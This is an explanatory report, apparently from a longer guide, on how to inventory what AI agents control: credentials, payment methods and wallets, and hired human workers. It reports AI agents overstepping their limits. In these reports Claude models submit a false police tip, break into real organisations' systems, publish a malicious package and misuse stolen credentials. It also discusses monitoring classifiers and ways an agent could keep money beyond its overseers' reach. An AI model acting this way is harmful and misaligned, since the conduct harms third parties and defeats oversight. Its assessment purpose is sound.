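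One of the forms was for a police tip line. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 8 October, after a technical review.

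The time for which an agent can go on misusing a tool has three parts:

time exposed = time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke

If disconnecting a browser takes one minute, that is about one part in 100,000 of the 72 days, so faster revocation would have changed almost nothing. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal effects. The police department's system had marked the tip as spam, so the tip never reached the department's crime centre, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic would have been just as slow to discover a tip that got past the spam filter.

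Anthropic had acted faster in July, once it knew where to look. It began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

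In all four incidents, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew the connection was open. An operator can't withdraw a tool it doesn't know the agent has, so an assessor should test the connections as well as read the documentation.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a software registry because it was treating the registry as part of a simulated attack. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Claude had also obtained a security company's credentials from one of those systems and used the credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure.

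A check before each action avoids this delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. But it can only stop what it recognises, and a classifier looking for escapes might have missed the police tip, which went through an ordinary form on a website Claude was supposed to be using.

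A narrower tool would have been more reliable there. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, yet it submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. A browser that could fill in forms but not send them would have prevented both mistakes. However, it couldn't have been used to test whether Claude can complete a booking, and operators grant wider access to avoid such limitations.

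### When someone else uses the tool

The hackers who returned to Binance in September first gained access to a second employee's computer through a fake job interview. According to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*, on 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' computers. One of those engineers had permission to deploy software, which the hackers used nine days later to reach the service that signs transactions. Over nearly four hours, they took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency.

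No secret keys leaked in the Binance hack, as the security specialist Goncalo Magalhaes noted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals, and Magalhaes observed that a secure key is little help once someone has compromised the software allowed to sign with it. The thieves controlled and benefited from the systems, though Binance still owned them.

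Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the new element in this theft and that none of the other steps needed a model. One of those steps relied on a deployment permission that Segal considered too broad. The hackers might have reached the same computers without the AI tool, and a narrower permission might have stopped them even with it.

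An internal AI tool is still an attractive target, because anyone who can give it instructions can use its permissions. If a tool can manage every engineer's computer, someone who steals one employee's login may be able to manage them all. A company can reduce this risk by limiting the tool to the permissions of the person instructing it. The assessor needs to know who can instruct a tool as well as what the tool can do.

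Halting withdrawals during the theft did not fully cut off the hackers either. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that they had used a feature of the Ethereum network so they could still move funds. Binance later cancelled the affected engineers' credentials and rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

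### What surveys show about agents' permissions

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the fullest public survey of deployed agents, documents 30 widely used products: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows. It describes them as they stood at the end of 2025, so newer products are missing. The project's website, AI Agent Index, rates autonomy on a scale where higher levels mean less human involvement. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business agents are at levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and 3 to 5 once deployed.

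For business agents, then, an assessor can't tell from a product's name how closely people supervise it. The survey also can't show what share of all agents can change things outside themselves, because, according to a summary in BestHub's *AI Agents*, it included only agents that could do so (those with write permissions).

Developers also share plenty of information about what their agents can do but withhold evidence about safety practices, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. *How are AI agents used?* counts only published tools, so it leaves out companies' private tools and can't show which credentials a given firm has attached to the published ones. An assessor has to get these facts from the operator and check them.

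### What to record for each tool

For the office agent, the record might look like this, with invented details:

| Tool | Scope | Issuer | Expiry | Who can revoke it | What outlasts revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar function | Create bookings but not delete them | Calendar service | One hour, with automatic renewal | The firm or the service | Bookings already made |
| Email account | Read all mail and write to anyone | Email provider | None | The firm or the provider | Sent messages, and replies that the agent has saved elsewhere |
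| Login to a glazier's website | Order work on the firm's account | The glazier | One year | The firm or the glazier | Orders already placed |
| Key to a cloud service | Start and stop servers, and create more keys | Cloud provider | 90 days | The firm or the provider | Running servers, copied files and possibly the new keys |

The assessor should define the scope of the agent's access by what the service allows, even if the agent's instructions forbid some of it. The assessor can check this by trying a forbidden action on a test calendar and seeing whether the service blocks it.

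The issuer matters because it may cancel a credential for its own reasons, such as a breach of its terms, and because it often has the only complete log of the credential's use. An expiry date limits the damage from misuse that nobody notices. A stolen credential that lasts an hour is useless the next day, unless the thief can renew it. The calendar function renews its credential automatically, so in practice the credential doesn't expire unless someone turns off the renewal.

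The entry under "who can revoke it" is more useful if it names a person rather than a department and gives a way to reach them at a weekend. The cloud key needs more care than the others because the agent can use it to create further keys. These may still work after the original is cancelled, so whoever revokes it has to find and cancel them too.

The last column depends on what the agent has already done, so the assessor has to read the logs and update the entry. For example, if the agent emails an order to a glazier on Monday and the firm closes the email account on Tuesday, the glazier will still arrive on Wednesday and expect payment.

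## Money: accounts, wallets and legal ownership

The office agent can pay the glazier on Wednesday only if it still has money in a form the glazier accepts. Money is the most flexible resource in the inventory because an agent can exchange it for most of the others. A calendar login is useful for little besides bookings, whereas $500 could buy software, server time, a day of somebody's work or some advertising. The agent can also wait to decide what to buy, so if it loses a tool next month, it can buy a replacement then.

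Each of these purchases needs a seller willing to deal with the agent. Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from making purchases in September 2026, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. United Airlines says it will keep personal AI assistants out of its booking systems, while Walmart says it will let customers authorise them. An agent may therefore be able to use the same card, with the same limit, at one company but not another. Its spending power can be much less than its balance, because it includes only what the agent can buy in the time available, from sellers who accept its form of money, before anyone stops the payment.

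### Cards and bank accounts

A company card gives access to credit. When the office agent pays the glazier's deposit, the card issuer advances the money and the firm must repay it.

Issuers disagree about whether agents should use cards. Mint reports that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents whose users gave them card details, while agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup if the customer allows it. Executives at other large banks think it is difficult or impossible to detect and block agents. So an issuer's ban is weak evidence that an agent can't pay by card.

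The payments company Stripe has a way to use cards from reluctant issuers. It creates a one-time virtual card for the exact price, lets the agent spend it, then charges the customer's real card. Someone who copies the virtual card's number after the purchase can't buy anything with it. However, merchants complain that they pay higher fees on these cards, and some have had trouble processing returns.

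A customer can dispute a card payment, but the agent's mistake may not be sufficient grounds. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that US consumer law treats a credit card payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. The consumer can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. These rules apply to consumers, so a firm with a company card relies more on its contract with the issuer.

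The person or firm named on a bank account has a claim on the bank for the balance, and an agent can use the account only through someone else's authority. If a US consumer gives an agent the login, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even when they go beyond what the consumer intended. For commercial payments and wire transfers, a bank that follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer to the payment even if nobody authorised it. According to Mondaq, the customer's position improves after telling the bank that the agent's authority has ended. Changing only the agent's instructions does not give the bank that notice.

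### Stablecoins and coins held by key

A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. A wallet contains the secret key that authorises these transfers, and anyone who has the key can spend the tokens.

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually by holding matching reserves. USDC, issued by Circle, is meant to be worth one dollar. Under Circle's *USDC Terms*, which apply outside the European Economic Area, transfers are irreversible, and only holders with a Circle account can exchange USDC for dollars with the company. Holders also declare that they are at least 18 years old, which makes sense only for a person. An agent can spend USDC from a wallet, but to exchange it for dollars it needs either somebody who can open a Circle account or another buyer.

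Circle can also block an address, the account number on the blockchain that a key controls. This stops all the coins there from moving, because Circle cannot block individual coins. Its policy is to block addresses only when its network's security is threatened or the law requires it. Its terms are broader and let it block any address that it decides may be linked to illegal activity. An assessor should record what Circle can do as well as what it says it will do.

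US law is now written on the basis that issuers have this power. The GENIUS Act (Public Law 119-27) defines a lawful order as one that may require an issuer to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer of" its stablecoins. Burning a coin destroys it. According to a Senate Banking Committee fact sheet on the bill, issuers would have to maintain the technical ability to freeze and burn wallets. But a freeze only affects coins that are still at the address. If a thief has already exchanged stolen USDC for another cryptocurrency, freezing the USDC affects whoever holds it now.

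Bitcoin and SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, have no issuer that can freeze them. Qu and colleagues point out that anyone with the key can control such coins without a verified identity, and that nobody can disable the wallet through the network's rules. These coins are therefore attractive for an agent that cannot open a bank account. The agent still needs sellers who accept cryptocurrency, though some providers of language models and cloud servers already do.

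Nobody can restore a lost key either. The cryptocurrency company Prime Trust lost the devices that gave access to one of its wallets, according to 404 Media's *Crypto Startup Prime Trust Files for Bankruptcy After Losing Password*. It kept accepting customers' deposits into that wallet for several years before it noticed. When the company filed for bankruptcy, about $38.9 million was stuck in the wallet, and it had spent about $76 million on replacement coins so that customers could withdraw.

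An assessor also needs to find out where an agent's key is stored. If it is in a file on the firm's server, the firm's administrator can copy it and move the money. Some agents never have the key. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers wallets that it manages, so an agent that uses one depends on Coinbase to sign its payments.

| Form | Title | Control | Who can freeze it | Who can reverse a payment |
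|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company card | The firm, which owes the issuer for purchases | The agent, up to the limit, and the firm | The firm or the issuer | The issuer, after a successful dispute |
| Bank account | The named person or firm | Anyone with a working login, and the bank | The bank, sometimes on a court's order | The bank, in limited cases |
| USDC | The person or firm that owns the address | Whoever has the key | Circle, for the whole address | Nobody, but the recipient can send it back |
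| Coins held by key alone | A person or firm | Whoever has the key | Nobody, through the network | Nobody, but the recipient can send them back |

Money is easiest for an overseer to take away from an agent when the agent spends it through a card. Cryptocurrency controlled by a private key is the best form for a thief, because the owner cannot cancel the coins after the theft. A court can order a person to return them, but it has to find that person first.

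### What payment standards record

The bank and the merchant usually see only that somebody used valid payment details. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to add evidence of what a person had approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines that evidence as signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket.

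If the person is present, they see the final basket and sign for it. If not, they sign limits in advance. For the office window, this would work as follows:

1. The agent drafts mandates with limits, such as one pane of glass for at most $400 from either of two glaziers. The drafts also name the agent's own public key, which others can use to check its signature.
2. An employee reads and signs them on a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved.
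3. A glazier's website sends the agent a signed checkout with the exact pane and price.
4. The agent signs mandates for that checkout and sends them along with the employee's.
5. The glazier and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits, again with ordinary code, and return receipts.

Each final mandate contains a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents, so the agent can't use the approval for a different basket. The important protection is that parties other than the agent check the limits, so if a malicious web page persuades the agent to pay $4,000 when that is over its limit, the payment fails.

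After the shopping agent offers a set of signed limits to one seller, the specification forbids it from offering them again unless it receives a rejection. Without this rule, the agent could spend $400 with each glazier on a single approval. The agent itself is responsible for following the rule, so an assessor should test whether the payment company would also notice a second use.

AP2 also does not cover how the agent works out what the person wants, how one shopping agent can pass its authority to another, or how to settle disputes. The mandates can show what each party saw and signed, but not who should bear the loss. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, which is developing specifications for purchases by agents.

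Signed limits also can't cover everything a person cares about. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags. US law does not yet settle that dispute between the user and the agent's provider. American Express ran into the same difficulty when it planned protection against agents' errors. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that customers may be unable to claim if they asked for something subjective, such as the "best" product. On 13 October 2026, American Express published its own framework for recording customers' instructions, but the framework had no live integrations.

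x402, a standard that began at Coinbase, records much less about the human. An agent requests a web resource, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. Coinbase says that payments settle in about a second. The signature covers the amount, recipient, network and expiry time, so nobody can change them afterwards. It proves that the wallet's key authorised the payment, but not that a person approved it or even knew about it.

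The x402 specification doesn't cover the buyer's budget. Coinbase's software offers optional limits on each payment, on total spending over a period and on whom the agent may pay. These limits run in the buyer's software, so an assessor should check that the agent can't edit that software or bypass it to use the wallet. Developers can also combine x402 with AP2, which provides a sample in which an agent buys something under signed limits and pays through x402.

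### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, an account on X and access to trading services. Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began giving small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who begged for money online. On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all its LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens.

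*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's creator, pashpashpash, attributes the loss to the agent losing its memory of a conversation. The agent had tried to call a tool with a name longer than 200 characters. The model's provider rejected the request, which made the conversation unusable. The creator then started a new session. The agent's identity files, notes and wallet survived, but it had never written down that it held the strangers' tokens, so it lost that knowledge with the old conversation.

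Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. From these it learned that it bought tokens and gave them to beggars, but not how many it already had. It bought about $300 worth for the new beggar, looked at its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed they all came from that purchase. If it had also checked the balance before buying, it could have calculated how many tokens it had just bought. A limit of $1,000 on any one payment would also have stopped the transfer, whatever the agent remembered.

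ForkLog (2026) repeats a different explanation from a user on X, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misread the units by a factor of 1,000. That could explain why the payment was much too large, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the mistaken amount matched the agent's whole balance. Pash's explanation accounts for the match, and Pash had access to the agent's logs, although nobody else appears to have checked them.

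Reports differ on what the tokens were worth. Pash put them at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives about $441,000 at the time of the transfer. ForkLog gives about $250,000 when the agent sent them, in line with the agent's own post, and about $440,000 after the price had risen. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, which is 9% of $441,000 or 16% of $250,000.

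The difference arises because the price of a token is what the next buyer will pay for a small amount. Many new tokens trade against a pool, a shared stock of the token and another currency. In a common design, the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the amount of currency stays constant, so each sale lowers the price. Ignoring fees, a seller receives:

proceeds = nominal value / (1 + tokens sold / tokens in the pool before the sale)

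Suppose a pool contains 10 million tokens and $100,000, so the price is one cent. Somebody with 40 million tokens appears to have $400,000. Selling 100,000 tokens would bring in about $990 of the nominal $1,000, but selling all 40 million at once would bring in only $400,000 / (1 + 4) = $80,000. No sale could bring in more than the $100,000 in the pool. These numbers are invented, and the pools for LOBSTAR may have worked differently, but the recipient also couldn't sell all their tokens at the quoted price.

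Waiting might have helped, since the price rose and new buyers arrived after the sale. An assessor should therefore ask how much an agent could raise by selling within a stated time, such as an hour or a month, and record that figure in the inventory instead of the number of tokens times the price. Lobstar Wilde's own wallet had reportedly recovered to over $300,000 by the end of the weekend, thanks to trading fees and the attention the mistake had attracted, but any part of that held in LOBSTAR would also have been hard to spend quickly.

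### Who owns the money in an agent's wallet

Pash gave Lobstar Wilde control of the wallet but could not make the agent its legal owner. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, state that under current law an AI system is property and cannot hold rights or owe duties. They describe this principle as nearly universal and give no example of a place where an AI can own anything, though most of the legal sources they cite are American. The $50,000 therefore most likely still belonged to Pash. Ownership of the strangers' gift is less clear because they sent it to an address they associated with the agent, but a court would probably look for a person behind the address.

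This arrangement has a precedent in ancient Rome, where slaves were not legal persons, but a master could let a slave manage and do business with a fund that the master owned, called a *peculium*. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, and liable up to the value of the fund for other transactions connected with it.

What an agent can do with money right away depends more on who controls it than on who legally owns it. A seller who receives valid coins rarely asks who owns them. Ownership matters when something goes wrong, because an agent cannot sue a thief or a contractor who never turns up, so a person or company has to do it. Creditors can also pursue the owner, and a court can order the owner to hand over a wallet's key.

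### A company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way for software to get most of the benefits of ownership without being a legal person. The proposal, set out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) and a longer article the following year, uses the limited liability company (LLC), a US type of business whose owners are called members. An LLC is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue. Its members can largely decide how it is run by writing an operating agreement.

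In Bayern's scheme, a person founds an LLC and writes an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides. The founder puts money into the company and then resigns as its only member. The company still owns the money, and the agreement gives the program's decisions legal effect, much as a contract can tie a price to a published index. The founder has to resign because a remaining member could change the agreement and overrule the program.

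Whether this works depends on whether an LLC can exist without members. Under a model statute that many US states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, because it is not on the statute's list of rules that members may not change. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), rejects Bayern's reading of the company statutes. A judge might also be reluctant to infer from the rule's absence from that list that legislators meant to let companies run with nobody in charge.

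In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepts that programs could control companies but objects to the consequences. Such a company would be useful for crime because it would have no human owner or manager to deter with prison. LoPucki also doubts that states would prevent such companies, because states compete for company registration fees.

US banks generally want the name of a person who controls a company before they open an account for it, so a memberless company might have to rely on cryptocurrency. Creditors could also sue the company and seize its assets, whereas they would have nobody to sue if the money were in an anonymous wallet. An agent that only wanted to keep its money might therefore be safer holding the key to such a wallet than owning the money through a company.

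Several US states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. These laws don't clearly prevent Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company, not the program. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 targets such arrangements more directly. It would bar AI systems from owning property and serving as directors, officers or managers of companies.

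## Hired labour: people who act for an agent

An agent can use the money in its wallet to pay people, whoever legally owns that money. The office agent already has an assistant who runs errands. If the assistant is ill on the day the glazier comes, the agent could pay a stranger to open the door.

### What a person adds

An agent that hires someone gains all the worker's physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects, without needing advanced robots (Krook, 2026). It also gains the worker's senses. In one example from *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook's analysis of the law on agents that hire people, an agent asks a worker whether some food smells bad before the worker delivers it.

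An adult worker can also sign contracts and open bank accounts, which the agent can't do in its own name because it isn't a legal person. But if a hired assistant rents a storage unit for the agent's deliveries, the assistant may be the legal tenant and could lock everyone else out. An inventory of the agent's resources should therefore show which contracts and accounts are in a worker's name.

Local knowledge and judgement are harder to list because they matter most when the instructions are incomplete. An assistant sent to measure the office window may know that the caretaker locks the gate at four and notice that the frame is too rotten to hold a new pane. The agent wouldn't have known to ask about either. A remote-controlled lock could save the agent from needing the assistant to open the door, but it couldn't detect the rotten frame.

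### Why an agent cannot own a worker's skill

Besides refusing errands or quitting, the assistant may tell the firm what the agent asked for. This makes workers a check on an agent, at least when they understand the job well enough to find it strange. Workers can also misunderstand a task. If the assistant measures only the visible glass and not the edges hidden inside the frame, the new pane will be too small, and the agent may not find out until the glazier tries to fit it.

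A long contract doesn't remove the risk that a worker will leave. Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, consider an entrepreneur who borrows from an investor to buy equipment for a project that also needs the entrepreneur's skill. The entrepreneur can't make a binding promise to stay. If the entrepreneur leaves, the investor can take the equipment but not the skill, so investors turn down some profitable projects.

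In an example from the 1991 draft of the paper, a project earns 10 in each of two periods and the equipment is worth nothing without the entrepreneur. Hart and Moore show that the entrepreneur can commit to work the first period for a wage of 2 and pay the investor the other 8, because the investor could seize the whole 10 if the entrepreneur broke that promise at the end of the period. But the entrepreneur can't commit to the same terms for the second period, because at the start of it the entrepreneur can quit, leave the investor with useless equipment and bargain for a better deal. In the model, each side is equally likely to make the decisive offer, so they split the 10 and the wage rises to 5.

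The investor does better if someone else would pay enough to rent the equipment. If the investor could rent it out for 7 in the second period, then under the same bargaining rules the investor would insist on 7, and the wage would rise only to 3. A rental of 4 would make no difference, because the investor can already expect 5.

An agent that hires people is in the investor's position, since it supplies the money and perhaps the tools. For a one-off errand, which fits within a single period, the agent can hold back the fee until the worker finishes, and can ask somebody else if the worker never turns up. An assistant who works for the agent for a long time learns which tradespeople are reliable and how the building works, so a newcomer becomes a poorer replacement and the assistant can ask for more pay. The agent can weaken the assistant's bargaining position by keeping notes on what the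 assistant knows or by giving some errands to a second person.

The model leaves out other features of real jobs. Its entrepreneur can earn nothing elsewhere, whereas a real assistant may have another offer and so a stronger bargaining position. But an assistant who expects more work next month has a reason to do this month's work well, which a stranger hired for one errand lacks.

### How RentAHuman works

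RentAHuman is an online marketplace that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Workers create profiles with their skills, location and rates. People can post jobs on the website, and software can post them through a Model Context Protocol server or another programming interface.

According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, whoever posts a job sets the task, the budget and the proof required. The payment stays in escrow until the poster has reviewed the proof and approved the work. Parolari (2026) reports in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* that an agent can choose the worker, but that the site's documentation also provides for a person to supervise and approve payments.

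Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The first few letters of each listing's account identifier depended on how the poster had connected to the site. These letters showed that 204 listings came through the ordinary website, 52 through the programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol server. The two software channels together accounted for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

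Software posted at least this share of the listings, because a program can also operate the ordinary website through a browser. The share doesn't show how many AI agents were hiring on their own initiative, because a person can write a listing and send it through a software channel. The timing of the listings suggests a lot of automation. The median gap between consecutive listings was 4 minutes in the software channels and 34 minutes on the website, and one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. After the launch week, the software channels' share fell to 24.3%.

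Apart from two joke listings offering about $1 million each, the posters offered between $1 and $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25.

The homepage gave a total of 12,049 "bounties", the site's word for paid tasks, which is about 40 times the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar found. The total was apparently the number of places for workers. One listing may ask for a single person and another for 500, and the 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places between them. Workers had filled 295 of these places, or under 3%.

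A listing's status is also weak evidence that somebody did the job and got paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. One researcher did a small task as part of an application, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

### Checking work the agent cannot see

Before releasing a payment, the agent has to decide whether the worker did the job. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied what posters ask workers to do and what proof they ask for. Searches on 31 May 2026 returned 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. YeckehZaare removed those that were not jobs, such as advertisements and people offering their own services, which left 779. Two coders read every listing independently, and a third person settled their disagreements.

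| Requirement | Listings | Share of 779 |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 450 | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 378 | 48.5% |
| Photo | 289 | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 241 | 30.9% |
| Video | 207 | 26.6% |
| Work, availability or evidence on several occasions | 151 | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 83 | 10.7% |

About half of the jobs on this site required no physical action. The figures describe what posters advertised, not what workers experienced, and posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. The coders also didn't separate proof that a job was done from the job itself. For example, a photo of a shopfront may be what the poster wants to buy or only evidence that the worker went there.

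Still, the table suggests that posters who can't watch the work often ask for evidence, which puts part of the burden of checking on workers. A worker may have to reveal their identity or stay available for a second check, and the advertised price doesn't reflect this. Listings with heavier demands for evidence had slightly fewer applications per place, but the difference disappeared once YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been public.

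Jobs labelled as coming from an agent or bot more often required physical action (75.0% against 44.7%) or included a request for photos (56.9% against 35.1%) than jobs labelled as coming from a human. That would make sense if agents mainly hire people for things software can't do or see. But there were only 72 agent or bot listings, posted under 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for half of them. YeckehZaare treats the differences as a hypothesis for a later study.

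An example with invented numbers shows how an agent could decide how much checking to pay for. Suppose it pays a stranger $25 to measure the window, one stranger in ten gets it wrong, and a wrong measurement wastes a $300 pane. The expected loss is 0.1 × $300 = $30. For another $5, the stranger also sends photos of the tape measure against the frame, which let the agent catch four mistakes out of five. This cuts the expected loss to $6 and adds about $2 on average for repeating failed jobs, so the photos are worth buying. Paying a second stranger $25 to measure again would not be worthwhile, because it would save at most the remaining $6. If the pane cost $3,000, the remaining expected loss would be $60 and the second measurement would probably be worth buying.

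Photos can also mislead, since the worker might have measured the wrong window or edited the picture. The agent could avoid much of this risk by paying the glazier to measure the window and fit the pane, on terms that make the glazier pay for any mistake. The glazier would probably charge more, but the person responsible for the measurement could then see the window.

### Many profiles and few jobs

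Soon after the launch, The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or about 1,000 workers per agent. By 11 February the site claimed to have almost 392,000 people. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reported that only a fraction of them had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid. In early December the site's homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles but did not list the number of completed jobs.

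Most of the demand seems to come from people. Liteplo told the newspaper El País in October that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). One worker earned $70 for standing in Budapest for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", but a human artist trying out the site had posted the job. Parolari adds that some registered workers had received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

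Pérez Colomé also cites YeckehZaare's finding that 676 of the 779 listings, or 87%, were labelled "human". The labels are unreliable because users or the platform supply them and outsiders can't verify them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 from the software channels. So software may have posted well over 9% of the jobs in May, the share labelled as coming from agents or bots.

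Weak demand suggests that agents rarely hire people through the site, but it is poor evidence that they couldn't. The median listing in February attracted 29 applications, so an agent offering $25 for a simple remote job would probably have found somebody. Finding someone who can reach a particular street this afternoon may be much harder. Teletica mentions a $40 package pickup in San Francisco that nobody completed for days. An assessor can learn more by posting a harmless errand near the office and timing it than by counting profiles.

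The agent also depends on the marketplace staying open. According to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*, Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for Mechanical Turk, its 21-year-old marketplace for small online tasks, which once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid work. Judging by their listings, RentAHuman's smaller rivals would have been poor substitutes. In May, YeckehZaare found one job on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. An agent would lose less from its marketplace closing if it had kept its workers' contact details and they were willing to deal with it directly.

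### Who the employer is when software posts the job

An agent can't legally be an employer, because it can't hold duties such as paying wages, so the most obvious candidate for employer is the person or firm that runs it. Krook compares an agent's user to a landlord who authorises someone else to rent out a property. On this view, if the office agent hires a stranger to open the door, the firm has hired that stranger, even if no employee saw the listing. The same reasoning would apply to the company behind an AI that hired and dismissed workers at a San Francisco shop.

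The platform could also be seen as the employer, as US workers have argued against companies that recruit people online to help train AI models. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes a Californian case in which Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. In mid-November the judge had not yet ruled on final approval. In a Texas case, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor sets pay rates, controls hours and monitors workers' screens, and that it wrongly classified its workers as contractors.

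The argument is weaker against RentAHuman, where the poster sets the budget, chooses the worker and approves the result. The Californian settlement wouldn't decide the question even for Scale AI, because the defendants admitted nothing. Someone who opens one door for $25 may well be an independent contractor, but still needs to know whom to pursue for an unpaid fee. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers couldn't reliably tell whether a human or a program had posted a job.

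### Who answers for harm

Whether the worker is an employee also affects who pays for accidents. In common-law countries such as the US and England, an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but not for that of independent contractors it hires. Suppose the office agent hires a stranger, who drops the old pane and injures a passer-by. The passer-by can sue the stranger. To get compensation from the firm, the passer-by would probably have to show that the stranger was really an employee or that the firm itself was careless, for example in letting the agent give dangerous instructions.

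Criminal responsibility is harder to assign because most crimes require guilty intent. Krook argues that a worker who doesn't know a task is part of a crime will usually lack that intent, and that an agent has no mind in the legal sense. The user may have asked for something lawful, and the developer may not have foreseen what the agent would do. Perhaps nobody is then responsible, which Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The gap is much smaller if the user intended the crime. Under UK law, someone who procures a crime can, if the police can identify them, face the same charge as the person who carries it out.

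Krook would fill the gap partly with strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent or carelessness. Users and workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. Krook also considers holding the AI itself responsible but finds it impractical.

The part about workers is the most open to dispute. Mehta and Deshkumar see workers as possible victims, because workers get instructions for a task but may not know its purpose. The two researchers would put more of the burden on the marketplace, which could label listings accurately, warn workers about risky jobs and require a person to approve the riskiest ones. They also tried seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after studying these.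 In Krook's favour, a worker can sometimes see a danger that no screening rule would catch, and liability gives that worker a reason to refuse.

Strict liability for users raises a similar difficulty, because a user may not be able to predict what an agent will do. But the user, unlike an injured stranger, chose to give the agent money and stands to gain from its work. Capping the user's liability at the value of the agent's funds, as Roman law did for some dealings with a *peculium*, would let users know the most they could lose. But if the agent had only $50, an injured stranger would get at most $50.

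## Influence: audiences, trust and reputation

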